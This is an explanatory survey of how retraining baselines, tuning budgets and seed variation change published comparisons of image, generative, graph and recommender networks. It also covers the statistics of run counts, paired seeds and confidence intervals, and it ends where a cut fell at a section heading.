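*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) compared networks on objects drawn with fragmented outlines. Convolutional networks averaged 32.5 per cent and transformers 31.2, which was not a significant difference. All the networks had trained on ImageNet, but with different recipes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture. *Semantic Depth Matters* (2025), a study of image networks' errors, controlled training more closely. It used the same training procedure for five convolutional networks, two transformers and a hybrid, except that the transformers had a separate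 learning rate.

### New loss functions for image search

Retraining has also shrunk the gains reported for new loss functions. Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, which is useful for image search. The contrastive loss, from 2006, pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. Many later papers reported new loss functions with more than double its accuracy.

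Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, retrained 14 methods with the same pretrained network, image augmentation and batch size. For each method and dataset, they ran a 50-step automatic search over the loss's own hyperparameters, using one half of the classes. They then trained with the best settings ten times and tested on the other half. The table gives the share of test images whose nearest neighbour was of the same class:

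| Loss | Year | Birds (%) | Cars (%) | Products (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |

On birds, none of the 13 other methods beat the contrastive loss. On cars and products, the best new losses led it by 3.7 and 3.1 points, well beyond the variation between runs. Musgrave and colleagues describe progress since 2006 as marginal. That is fair relative to the gains that papers had claimed, but the 3.7-point gain on cars removes about a fifth of the errors. Two of the new losses, CosFace and ArcFace, came from face recognition, and metric-learning papers had consistently left such losses out of their comparisons.

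The old losses looked so weak partly because of one poor implementation. A 2016 paper used only half as many pairs as there were images in each batch, so a batch of 32 used 16 of the 496 possible pairs. It also set the margin of the triplet loss to 1, when the best value is usually about 0.1. Most later papers copied its low scores.

Other papers changed the network along with the loss. One widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet-50, while competing methods used GoogLeNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet-50 scored 48.7 per cent on birds and GoogLeNet scored 41.1. Most papers also had no validation set and tuned directly on the test images.

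The shared batch size of 32 put one newer method, FastAP, at a disadvantage. It scored lowest on bird images, but with batches of 256 it performed about as well as the others.

### Tuning image generators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which makes images, against a discriminator, which tries to tell them from real ones. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven GANs that differ mainly in their loss functions, using nearly the same architecture for all of them. For each GAN on each of four datasets, they tried 100 random hyperparameter settings, then retrained the GAN with the best one using 50 seeds.

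They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better. FID passes real and generated images through a pretrained classifier and compares the averages and spreads of its internal features. For a single feature with averages μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, it would be

FID = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

The table shows the original GAN in its usual form, called non-saturating, and three later ones:

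| Method | Handwritten digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating GAN | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |

Lucic and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence of any GAN consistently outperforming the non-saturating GAN. Yet WGAN had a lower average FID on all four datasets, and on three of them the difference was too large to be explained by the random seed. Their results better support the conclusion that the ranking depends on the dataset and on the tuning budget, which also affected the ranking of text classifiers in the work of Dodge and colleagues. WGAN was also more sensitive than the non-saturating GAN when they reused hyperparameter ranges from another dataset.

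They tested only one small architecture and warned that the methods might differ more on larger networks. *StudioGAN* (2022) later put 30 GANs, including larger designs, into one software library and still found differences. StyleGAN2 tended to produce more varied images than BigGAN, but of lower quality.

### Architecture search by language-model agents

In 2026, language models were designing both networks and training recipes, which made it harder to tell whether a gain came from the network or the recipe. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026), agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed up to 160 networks, each with its own recipe. The agents then turned the best network into a search space, and a conventional evolutionary search tried up to 160 variations.

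The system beat the best published results on 11 of 17 tasks, which included images, audio and physics. That count comes from comparing single runs with copied published scores, and the older networks had been trained with other recipes. When Jeong and colleagues repeated six tasks with ten seeds, the average error on one of them, Language, was 2.10 per cent, compared with 0.49 in the main results and a best published error of 2.08.

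They also ran two experiments to separate the architecture from the recipe. In the first, they took the first network the agents had proposed and spent 160 trials improving only its recipe. They compared this with 160 trials in which the agents could change both. The table gives test errors, and the last column divides the improvement from recipe tuning by the improvement from changing both:

| Task | First network | Recipe tuned | Both changed | Recipe's share |
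|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 77.32 | 68.41 | 45.08 | 28% |
| NinaPro | 13.81 | 10.32 | 8.35 | 64% |
| Darcy Flow | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 18% |
| CIFARTile | 69.64 | 57.23 | 11.20 | 21% |
| Chesseract | 44.57 | 40.93 | 33.84 | 34% |
| Language | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.85 | No gain from changing both |

On four of the six tasks, most of the improvement required a new architecture. This doesn't contradict the ResNet-50 results, because the starting points were different. ResNet-50 was a proven design with an outdated training recipe, while the agents' first networks were untested. On CIFARTile, a task with four classes, guessing would give an error of about 75 per cent, and the first network did little better. A design that poor leaves more room for a better architecture to help.

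The second experiment retrained the final networks with the fixed recipe of einspace, an earlier search method, and compared them with einspace's published scores. The networks still won on four of the six tasks. On CIFARTile, their lead shrank from 28.8 points to 19.3, and on Chesseract, which involves predicting the results of chess games, it grew from 6.8 to 7.4. On Spherical, it fell from 27.7 to 7.5, so about three quarters of that lead depended on the agents' recipe. On Darcy Flow, a fluid-flow problem, the networks went from leading to trailing, probably in part because einspace's recipe trains for 200 passes over the data and the agents' trains for 1,000.

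## What did retraining find for graph networks and recommender systems?

For graph networks, retraining removed most of the published advantage of newer designs over older ones, though a few gains remained. For recommender systems, simple methods often beat neural networks when researchers tuned both.

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by chemical bonds or people joined by friendships. A graph neural network stores a vector for each node. In every layer, each node combines its own vector with those of its neighbours, a process called message passing. The graph convolutional network (GCN), a classic design, computes

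h′ᵥ = σ( Σᵤ hᵤW / √(dᵤdᵥ) )

Here the sum runs over node v and its neighbours, d is a node's number of neighbours plus one, W is a matrix of learned weights and σ is a simple nonlinear function. After three layers, a node has information only from nodes up to three edges away. Graph transformers add attention between every pair of nodes, so distant nodes can affect each other directly. Full attention takes computation that grows with the square of the number of nodes, so it is worthwhile only if it brings a real gain in accuracy.

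### Networks that ignore the edges

In 2020, Errica and colleagues retrained five graph networks on nine datasets in more than 47,000 experiments. The task was to classify whole graphs, for example to decide whether a protein is an enzyme. Some earlier papers had used the same held-out graphs to choose their settings and to report their accuracy, which inflates the score.

Errica and colleagues avoided this with nested model selection. They divided each dataset into ten parts and used each part once as the test set. Each time, they set aside some graphs from the other nine parts for validation, trained a network with every candidate setting, and kept the setting with the best validation score. They measured accuracy on the test part only after choosing the setting, and the final score is the average over all ten parts. With 50 candidate settings, this takes 500 search runs for one network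 on one dataset.

The comparison also included baselines that saw node features but not the edges between nodes. On three of the chemical datasets, none of the five graph networks beat the baseline. On a fourth, NCI1, the graph networks were clearly better, so message passing kept an advantage there after retraining.

When graph networks tie with a baseline that ignores edges, the edges may contain little useful information for the task, or the networks may fail to use it. Either way, the dataset is poorly suited to comparing two kinds of message passing. *Invariant-Based Weight Sharing for Message Passing* (2026) therefore adds artificial datasets in which graph structure is essential. It also reports results under both the nested protocol and an older one, because published scores exist for each.

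Baselines that ignore edges are useful for testing newer systems too. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (2026) compares GraphLLMs, which combine graphs with large language models, against several simple methods. One method classifies each node from the words in its text, giving rare words more weight. Another first spreads the same word statistics along the edges, so the difference between the two shows what the edges add. Each method gets 50 tuning trials, with the best chosen by validation accuracy. The method representing each family is also fixed in advance, which prevents picking the best baseline separately for each dataset.

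### What happened to the long-range gap

The Long-Range Graph Benchmark, from 2022, contains five datasets chosen because their tasks seemed to require information from distant nodes. It reported that transformers did much better than classic networks, and presented this as evidence that the datasets were suitable for testing long-range reasoning. That inference fails if the gap arose because the classic networks were badly tuned.

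Tönshoff, Ritzert and colleagues (2023), in *Where Did the Gap Go?*, retrained three classic networks and GPS, a graph transformer that also uses message passing. They tuned depth, dropout, learning rate and other settings for each, within a limit of 500,000 parameters. The table shows test scores averaged over four seeds. Lower is better for Peptides-struct, and higher is better for the others:

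| Dataset | Best classic network, published | GPS, published | Best classic network, retuned | GPS, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peptides-func | 0.607 | 0.654 | 0.686 | 0.653 |
| Peptides-struct | 0.336 | 0.250 | 0.246 | 0.251 |
| PascalVOC-SP | 0.287 | 0.375 | 0.388 | 0.444 |
| COCO-SP | 0.264 | 0.341 | 0.292 | 0.388 |

The claim that tuning closes the gap between the classic networks and GPS holds for the two peptide datasets but not for the two photograph datasets. On the peptide datasets, which involve predicting properties of small protein-like molecules, all three classic networks overtook GPS. On PascalVOC-SP, where the nodes are patches of photographs, GPS kept about two thirds of its lead. On COCO-SP, a larger dataset of the same kind, its lead grew from 0.077 to 0.096.

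Most of the change on the peptide datasets came from the prediction head, the last part of the network, which turns a summary of the whole graph into an answer. The published classic networks used a single linear layer. Switching to two layers alone removed almost the entire gap on Peptides-struct, while GPS scored about the same with either head. Tönshoff and colleagues suggest that the answer depends nonlinearly on information from the whole graph. GPS can process this information nonlinearly in every layer, but a classic network with a linear head cannot do so at all.

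On the photographs, much of the improvement came from rescaling the inputs. The features of the image patches differ in scale by orders of magnitude, and nearly all earlier work used them unchanged. Tönshoff and colleagues subtracted each feature's mean and divided by its standard deviation. On PascalVOC-SP, this accounted for at least half of the gain for GPS and two of the classic networks.

On the fifth dataset, PCQM-Contact, the metric can determine which network scores best. A network predicts which atoms in a molecule are close together in space, and its score is the average of 1 divided by the rank it gives each correct partner. Suppose an atom has two correct partners and the network ranks them first and second. The raw score is (1 + 1/2)/2 = 0.75. If the scorer removes the other correct partner before computing each rank, both partners rank first and the score is 1. The benchmark's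 paper describes this second method, but its released code used the first.

After tuning, GPS and the best classic network both scored about 0.35 under the first scoring method and 0.37 under the second. When Tönshoff and colleagues also stopped counting an atom as a candidate partner for itself, GPS led by 0.470 to 0.467. All these scores came from the same predictions.

Tönshoff and colleagues varied one setting at a time, ran each configuration once and tried only three depths, so a wider search might improve any of the networks. They had less reason than most to favour either type of network, since three of them had developed CRaWl, a rival to both. One of the three, Martin Ritzert, later built the leaderboard that revealed many outdated baseline scores in graph papers.

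### Classic networks with newer parts

Luo, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines*, ran a broader test on 18 node classification datasets. They tuned three classic networks, GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE, and retrained seven graph transformers with the same search ranges, plus any settings specific to each transformer. For the classic networks, they also searched over whether to use normalisation and residual connections.

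At least one classic network beat every transformer on 17 of the 18 datasets. Most leads were small, with a median of 0.37 points, and some were well within the variation between runs. On a network of 2.4 million products, for example, GraphSAGE scored 83.89 per cent and the best transformer 83.82. The count of 17 may favour the classic networks because it pools three of them, but GCN alone beat all seven transformers on 13 datasets. This is strong evidence that the older design is at least competitive.

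The source of the improvement differed between datasets. Cora consists of scientific papers linked by citations, and Roman-Empire consists of words from a Wikipedia article, linked by order and grammar:

| Network | Cora (%) | Roman-Empire (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, published | 81.6 | 73.7 |
| GCN, tuned | 85.1 | 91.3 |
| Tuned GCN without dropout | 83.5 | 85.1 |
| Tuned GCN without residual connections | Not used | 74.8 |
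| Best transformer | 84.8 | 92.7 |

On Cora, the best GCN used neither normalisation nor residual connections, so its 3.5-point gain came from ordinary settings such as dropout, width and depth. On Roman-Empire, removing the residual connections eliminated nearly all of a 17.6-point gain. Polynormer, a transformer, still led there by 1.4 points, more than the usual variation between runs.

In *Unlocking the Potential of Classic GNNs for Graph-level Tasks* (2025), the same three researchers moved on to 14 datasets that mostly involve whole graphs. They gave GCN, GIN and GatedGCN up to six additions: edge features, normalisation, dropout, residual connections, feed-forward layers and positional encodings, which describe where a node sits in the graph. The resulting networks, called GCN+, GIN+ and GatedGCN+, came first on eight of the datasets, and at least one of them was in the top three on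 each of the 14.

Some of these results depended heavily on dropout. Removing it from GatedGCN+ lowered accuracy on a graph version of CIFAR-10 from 77.2 to 70.4 per cent, a relative fall of 8.8 per cent. GatedGCN+ beat every transformer in the comparison on that dataset, but without dropout it would have trailed GPS, which scored 72.3 per cent. On PascalVOC-SP, removing dropout lowered the score from 0.426 to 0.339, a relative fall of 20.4 per cent.

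Luo and colleagues report that 97 per cent of the best dropout rates were 0.2 or less and 64 per cent were 0.1 or less, whereas their earlier experiments on classifying nodes had typically needed higher rates. Reusing a rate from one kind of task could therefore put a baseline at a disadvantage on the other, since the right strength of regularisation depends on the data as well as the network.

The additions also shrank the two leads that GPS had kept after retraining in the 2023 study. GatedGCN+ scored 0.426 on PascalVOC-SP and 0.380 on COCO-SP, which reduced GPS's leads to 0.018 and 0.008. The COCO-SP lead fell by more than 90%.

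However, the 2025 study reports previously published scores for the transformers. Luo and colleagues retrained the transformers with the same search ranges, but their own runs were no better. Using the higher scores favors the transformers, but the study does not show whether a search designed for transformers could have improved them as much as the additions improved the classic networks.

### Is it still the old baseline?

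Luo and colleagues describe their 2024 work as slight hyperparameter tuning, and they treat each addition as a hyperparameter. But residual connections and feed-forward layers are part of the architecture because, unlike dropout and the learning rate, they change what the network computes after training. The 17.6-point gain on Roman-Empire therefore comes mostly from a different architecture, and the gain on Cora comes from tuning a familiar one.

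GCN's inventors had already tried residual connections in the original 2017 paper, so these are not new to the architecture. The feed-forward layers are harder to count as part of the original design, because Luo and colleagues took that idea from graph transformers.

Whether GCN+ is a fair baseline depends on the claim being tested. Papers on graph transformers usually credit global attention for their results. Testing this requires a network with the transformer's other useful parts but no global attention, and GCN+ comes close. The ConvNeXt experiments served the same purpose for images by improving a convolutional network without adding attention. If GCN+ matches a transformer, global attention was not necessary for the score, whether or not GCN+ should still be called a GCN.

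A paper could instead claim only that its network is better than GCN as normally used. The fair baseline would then be a tuned GCN without the borrowed layers, which the newer network would easily outperform on Roman-Empire. Reporting both baselines would separate the benefit of attention from that of the other components added with it.

### Nodes with several labels

Many nodes have more than one label. For example, a protein can have several functions, and a blogger several interests. Researchers have designed networks that model the relations between labels. *Rethinking Multi-Label Node Classification* (Xiao and Zhang, 2026) compared one of these, CorGCN, with tuned classic networks on five datasets. The table shows macro-AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random node with a given label above one without it, averaged over labels. Guessing would score 50.

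| Dataset | CorGCN | Plain GCN | GCN with normalisation, dropout and residual connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humloc | 77.3 | 67.7 | 79.4 |
| PPI | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.9 |
| BlogCatalog | 54.5 | 62.2 | 61.5 |
| PCG | 64.9 | 65.1 | 64.0 |
| Delve | 96.8 | 92.7 | 98.5 |

The strengthened GCN won on every dataset except PCG. Xiao and Zhang suggest that modelling the relations between labels may still help there. Their results make this doubtful, because the plain GCN was level with CorGCN on PCG, and a version without residual connections scored 66.2 and was also slightly ahead of CorGCN on the two other measures reported for it. But choosing that version for its test score would repeat the error that nested model selection is meant to prevent, so the PCG result is best read as a tie.

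Some of the classic networks were still poorly tuned. Removing dropout on PPI, a dataset of interacting proteins, raised macro-AUC from 85.4 to 91.0, even though the search range included a dropout rate of zero. The full network scored 85.4 in this test but 82.9 in the main comparison, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. These problems cast more doubt on the size of GCN's lead over CorGCN on PPI than on whether GCN leads. The paper also gives search ranges only for the classic networks, so CorGCN may have had less tuning.

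### Proposals for better graph benchmarks

Some graph researchers have concluded that better baselines will not be enough. In the 2025 position paper *Graph Learning Will Lose Relevance Due To Poor Benchmarks*, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks overlook real-world problems and concentrate on a few kinds of data. They call for realistic tasks, standard evaluation rules and datasets large enough to train general-purpose models.

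*GraphBench* (2025) puts several of these ideas into practice, with datasets from areas such as social networks, chip design and weather. It fixes the task, data split, input features and scoring code for each dataset. Those rules would have prevented the confusion over rescaled inputs and the PCQM-Contact metric. But they do not require researchers to tune a baseline as hard as their own network, and unequal tuning was the main problem on the peptide datasets.

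*LRIM* addresses a different weakness of the Long-Range Graph Benchmark, which is that a classic network might do well on the peptide datasets without using long-range information. It takes its tasks from the Ising model, a well-understood model of magnetism, so that they provably depend on distant nodes.

### Simple recommenders against neural ones

A recommender system predicts which films, songs or products people will like from records of what they have rated, bought or clicked. One of the oldest methods, nearest neighbours, recommends items that resemble the ones a person already chose. Another, matrix factorisation, learns a vector p for each user and a vector q for each item, and predicts a rating from their dot product:

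predicted rating = p · q = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …

If a user's vector is (1.2, 0.5) and a film's is (0.8, −0.4), the prediction is 0.96 − 0.20 = 0.76, which the system usually adds to an average rating. Training adjusts the vectors to reduce the squared error on known ratings, plus a penalty on large vectors. The strength of that penalty matters a lot because most people rate only a few items.

From about 2016, researchers proposed many neural networks to replace older recommendation methods. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined 18 of them in 2019. Raff (2021), in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, reports that the three could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and that better-tuned baselines could outperform six of those seven.

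Eleven of the 18 methods never reached the comparison, so they can't be counted as failures, and some might have done well with complete code and data. The seventh method tested, a type of neural network called a variational autoencoder, beat the nearest-neighbour baselines but did not consistently beat a carefully tuned linear model.

The networks in the six papers worked as described, but the authors had compared them with weak baselines. Raff notes that his records of attempts to reproduce 255 papers would not have revealed this problem, because they cover only whether a paper's stated results hold up.

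### Matrix factorisation after tuning

In 2019, Steffen Rendle and two colleagues studied one benchmark, MovieLens 10M, which contains ten million film ratings. For five years, papers had reported new methods that beat matrix factorisation on it. Rendle and his colleagues set up plain matrix factorisation carefully and got a lower error than any of the newer methods had reported.

Rendle and colleagues compared this with the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings that ran from 2006 to 2009. Simple methods eventually did very well there, but only after a large community had spent years improving them. The researchers concluded that a baseline is trustworthy only when many people have had a reason to tune it.

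The comparison on MovieLens 10M was one-sided because it retuned matrix factorisation but used published scores for the newer methods. It shows that the papers proposing those methods had not established an improvement over matrix factorisation, but the newer methods might also have improved with more tuning.

Neural collaborative filtering, a popular method from 2017, replaces the dot product of the user and item vectors with a small multilayer perceptron that learns how to combine them. In 2020, Rendle and three other researchers found that a well-tuned dot product was clearly more accurate on the two datasets from the 2017 paper, even though a large enough perceptron can in theory approximate a dot product or almost any other function.

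Rendle and colleagues then trained perceptrons to imitate a dot product, and found that this took a large network and a lot of data. A more flexible architecture can do worse in practice because it has to learn something that the simpler one has built in. Using the dot product also takes much less computation, since fast search methods can find the items with the highest scores without checking every one.

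### Baseline tuning since 2023

Weak baselines remained common in recommender research. Shehzad and Jannach found in 2023 that many papers barely documented how they had tuned their baselines. They then took a group of recent neural recommenders and compared a tuned version of each with untuned versions of the others. Under those conditions, any of the methods could appear to beat the state of the art.

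In another 2023 study, Klenitskiy and Vasilev compared SASRec and the newer BERT4Rec, two Transformers that predict the next item a person will choose. Most papers had found BERT4Rec better, but the two models used different losses. For each prediction, SASRec's loss compared the correct item with one randomly chosen wrong item, while BERT4Rec's compared it with every other item in the catalogue. When Klenitskiy and Vasilev trained SASRec with BERT4Rec's loss, it was more accurate than BERT4Rec and trained faster, so BERT4Rec's apparent advantage had come from its loss rather than its architecture.

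Faulty software can weaken a baseline as well. In 2024, Milogradskii and colleagues examined Bayesian personalised ranking, a 2009 method for training matrix factorisation to rank the items a user has chosen above others. Several widely used implementations differed from the original description, and some were far less accurate as a result. A correct, well-tuned version came close to the best recent methods. On a large dataset of songs, it beat the kind of variational autoencoder that had done best in the 2019 study.

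## How large must a difference be to count?

A difference between two architectures is evidence only if it is clearly larger than the differences between repeated runs of the same architecture. The noise floor, which is the spread of scores from one model trained with different seeds, varies a great deal. For the image classifiers in Huang's *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (2026), reliably detecting a 0.2-point gain takes from about 7 to about 187 runs of each network.

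### Where the variation comes from

In 2021, Bouthillier and colleagues measured each source of variation separately on five tasks, including image classification, sentiment analysis and predicting how proteins bind. They trained each network 200 times per source, changing only that source. To study hyperparameter search, they repeated each search 20 times, with up to 200 trials per search.

| Source | What changes between runs | Relative size |
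|---|---|---|
| Data split | Which examples are in the training and test sets | Largest |
| Initialisation | The starting weights | Generally less than half the variance from the data split |
| Data order | The order of the training examples | About the same as initialisation |
| Hyperparameter search | The settings that the search finds | On average, about the same as initialisation |
| Hardware arithmetic | How rounding errors add up | Removable on four tasks, but not on image segmentation |

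The variances can't simply be added, because the sources interact.

The data split matters so much mainly because test sets are small. If a network has true accuracy p, its score on m independent test examples has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/m). At 95 per cent accuracy, that is 0.22 percentage points for 10,000 examples and 0.69 for 1,000. Bouthillier and colleagues found that this formula fitted the variation they observed. Most benchmarks fix the split, which hides this variation but doesn't remove it, since another split might favour a different network.

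Hardware arithmetic varies because computers round every sum, so the order of addition can change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit, and a graphics processor that adds numbers in parallel may add them in a different order each time. *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep-Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2021) lists such effects among the reasons that identical training runs produce different networks.

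Controlling one source of variation often does little, because the others can produce almost as much by themselves. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter language model five times under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied and 0.0072 when only the order did. One explanation, given in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), is that training magnifies tiny differences. In that paper's experiments, changing a single weight by the smallest amount the computer can store caused roughly as much variation in the final score as any other source.

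Rounding errors don't always have such large effects. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) retrained an image generator 24 times with every seed fixed, so that only the hardware arithmetic varied. The weights typically ended up 5 to 6 per cent apart, but the standard deviation of the FID score was only 0.05, compared with 0.44 when all the seeds varied. In the LSTM experiments of Melis and colleagues, by contrast, repeating a run with the same seed produced almost as much variation as changing the seed.

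### Why sharing one seed doesn't help

Researchers who have enough compute for only one run of each network often use the same seed for a fair comparison, but two architectures with the same seed can still start with different weights. The software draws random numbers in sequence, so adding or removing a layer changes which numbers the later layers receive. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a comparison in which researchers removed part of a network's attention mechanism and kept the seed. Of the 140 blocks of weights that the two versions shared, 53 started with different values.

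Even with matching starting weights, a seed that is lucky for one architecture can be unlucky for another. Abu Ayyash (2026), in *Three-Phase Transformer*, tested a Transformer that divides each token's vector into N equal parts and rotates the parts by different angles. With seed 42 and 123 million parameters, the version with three parts had a lower perplexity than the version with one, and it was ahead at all 30 checkpoints during training. Abu Ayyash then trained both versions with two more seeds:

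| Seed | Perplexity, N = 3 | Perplexity, N = 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 16.063 | 16.166 | −0.103 |
| 1 | 16.239 | 16.110 | +0.129 |
| 100 | 16.215 | 16.008 | +0.207 |
| Mean | 16.172 | 16.094 | +0.078 |

Seed 42 gave the three-part version its best result and the one-part version its worst. With the other two seeds, the one-part version won by a wider margin than it had lost by with seed 42. The 30 checkpoints all came from the same two runs, so they shared the same chance effects and were weaker evidence than they had seemed. Abu Ayyash concluded that the two versions are statistically indistinguishable.

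Using more seeds reduces only the variation that the seeds control. If k runs have something else in common, such as the data split or the result of one hyperparameter search, their scores are correlated, and the variance of their mean is

σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρσ²

where σ² is the variance of a single run and ρ is the correlation between runs. As k grows, the first term disappears but the second approaches ρσ². If ρ is 0.5, even a thousand runs are no better than two independent ones.

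In Bouthillier and colleagues' experiments, varying only the initial weights never gave a more precise estimate of performance than about two fully independent repetitions, however many runs they used. Varying everything except the hyperparameter search was as precise as between 2 and 100 independent repetitions, depending on the task. With this second method, 100 runs took 21 hours, whereas repeating the search for every run took 1,070 hours.

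### How many runs are enough

Suppose two networks have the same noise floor σ and a true difference of δ, and researchers train each n times with independent seeds. The difference between their average scores then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To be significant at the 5 per cent level, the measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. To pass that threshold 80 per cent of the time, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. Setting δ equal to (1.96 + 0.84) · σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

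n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 σ²/δ²

Huang trained three networks 50 times each on three sets of images, for a total of 450 runs. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy in points, followed by the number of runs per network needed to detect a 0.2-point difference between two networks that are both that noisy:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.14 (8 runs) | 0.24 (23) | 0.27 (29) |
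| ViT-Tiny | 0.23 (21) | 0.46 (83) | 0.44 (76) |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.13 (7) | 0.33 (43) | 0.69 (187) |

Across datasets, ConvNeXt-Tiny has both the lowest and the highest noise floor, so an estimate from one dataset can be badly wrong for another. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. The formula treats σ as known, so it gives slightly too few runs when samples are small. If researchers estimate σ from the same runs, the 7 becomes 8.

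A difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore also look at how often one network beats the other when each is trained once. They suggest that an improvement is meaningful if the better network wins at least 75 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a difference of about one standard deviation if scores are normally distributed. They calculate that detecting an improvement of that size takes 29 runs of each network. This is more than the formula above gives, mainly because they accept only a 5 per cent chance of missing the improvement rather than 20 per cent.

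They also simulated the common shortcut of accepting any gain as large as those in earlier papers. With one run of each network, this rule accepted about 10 per cent of useless changes and missed about 75 per cent of meaningful ones. Averaging 50 runs reduced the false successes to under 5 per cent but raised the misses to about 90 per cent, because the threshold stayed the same even though averaging had made smaller gains detectable. A test based on how often each network wins accepted about 5 per cent of useless changes and missed about 30 per cent of meaningful ones.

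### Can training logs replace extra runs?

Huang tested whether training logs could reduce the number of runs needed. If a run's validation loss a third of the way through training predicts its final accuracy, removing the predictable part of the variation between final scores makes the comparison more precise. Huang adjusted each network's scores separately and left the measured difference between the networks unchanged.

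With 50 runs per network, the adjustment narrowed the confidence intervals (the ranges of plausible differences) by 1.9 to 8.8 per cent in eight of nine comparisons. Because the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, this is equivalent to using 52 to 60 runs without the adjustment. With 10 runs per network, the adjustment widened all nine intervals because there were too few runs to estimate it accurately.

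The method therefore saves few runs when many are needed, and is counterproductive if only a few are possible. On Tiny-ImageNet, it narrowed the intervals for ConvNeXt-Tiny's comparisons by 1.9 and 2.7 per cent, which would reduce the number of runs needed from 187 to about 180. Searching the logs for the statistic that best predicted final accuracy was riskier still, increasing the variance for six of the nine combinations of network and dataset.

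### Paired runs

Training both networks on the same data splits, in the same order and with the same seeds, and then analysing the difference within each pair can improve precision without adding runs. If each network's score has variance σ² and the two scores have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), compared with 2σ² for unrelated runs. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the number of runs needed. In a comparison of two small Transformers, *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026) reports that pairing by seed reduced the standard deviation by about 30 per cent, roughly the reduction expected from a correlation of 0.5. This estimate comes from three seeds.

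Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing runs wherever possible. They expect pairing the initial weights of two different architectures to help little but do no harm. But *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) shows that pairing reduces variance only if the paired scores are positively correlated. In Abu Ayyash's comparison the correlation was negative, and the paired differences had a standard deviation of 0.16, compared with the 0.12 expected from uncorrelated runs with the same noise. With only three seeds, that could be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a shared seed makes a comparison more precise.

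Papers need to publish the score for each seed so that readers can calculate the standard deviation of the difference between two networks. As *Geometry-Guided Layerwise FFN Width Allocation in Transformers* (2026) points out, the two networks' own standard deviations don't determine it.

### What a confidence interval covers

For n paired runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true difference is

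mean difference ± t · s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences and t depends on the number of pairs. It is 4.30 for three pairs, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten. For Abu Ayyash's three seeds, the interval is 0.08 ± 0.40, so the data are compatible with a lead of 0.32 for the three-part version or 0.48 for the one-part version. This is more informative than calling the difference "not significant", because it shows how large an advantage the experiment could have missed.

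Some papers use 1.96 instead of the t value even with three seeds, so their "95 per cent" intervals would contain the true difference only about 81 per cent of the time.

Intervals can also leave out the variation that matters most. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), a comparison of small language models, computes intervals by resampling the test documents and notes that they exclude variation between seeds. Such intervals work for comparing particular trained networks but are too narrow for comparing architectures. Dufour and colleagues trained 25 copies of their image generator and scored ten sets of images from each. Retraining changed the FID 3.2 times as much as generating new images from the same network, and the best and worst scores were 2.1 points apart.

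Repeating runs with different seeds also can't correct for unsuitable training settings. *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (2026) trained a four-layer Transformer and a network that reuses its layers with three seeds each. The Transformer's loss was lower by 0.199, and the standard deviations were only 0.004 and 0.009. In another of the paper's experiments, with different settings, the Transformer's loss was higher by 0.278. Both gaps are far too large to be seed noise, so deciding which network is better requires tuning the settings for both.

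### Testing many changes at once

Suppose researchers test 20 useless changes, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing as an improvement. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 per cent

With the usual two-sided test, half of the false results would be apparent losses, so the chance of at least one false improvement in 20 attempts is 40 per cent. A single success among them is therefore weak evidence.

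With 20 tests, a Bonferroni correction requires each change to be significant at the 0.25 per cent level. This raises the 1.96 in the sample-size formula to 3.02 and nearly doubles the number of runs, from 7 to 13 at the lowest of Huang's noise floors and from 187 to 356 at the highest. Bouthillier and colleagues note that the correction becomes very strict with many competitors, and that the winner of a contest with hundreds of entrants is always somewhat arbitrary.

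Tests that share a baseline, as in Zhao and colleagues' study of Transformer modifications, are not independent, so the chance of at least one false success is lower than 64 per cent. But false successes tend to come in groups. The correction must also count the changes that researchers tried but never published, and readers usually can't know about those.

### Why the best seed misleads

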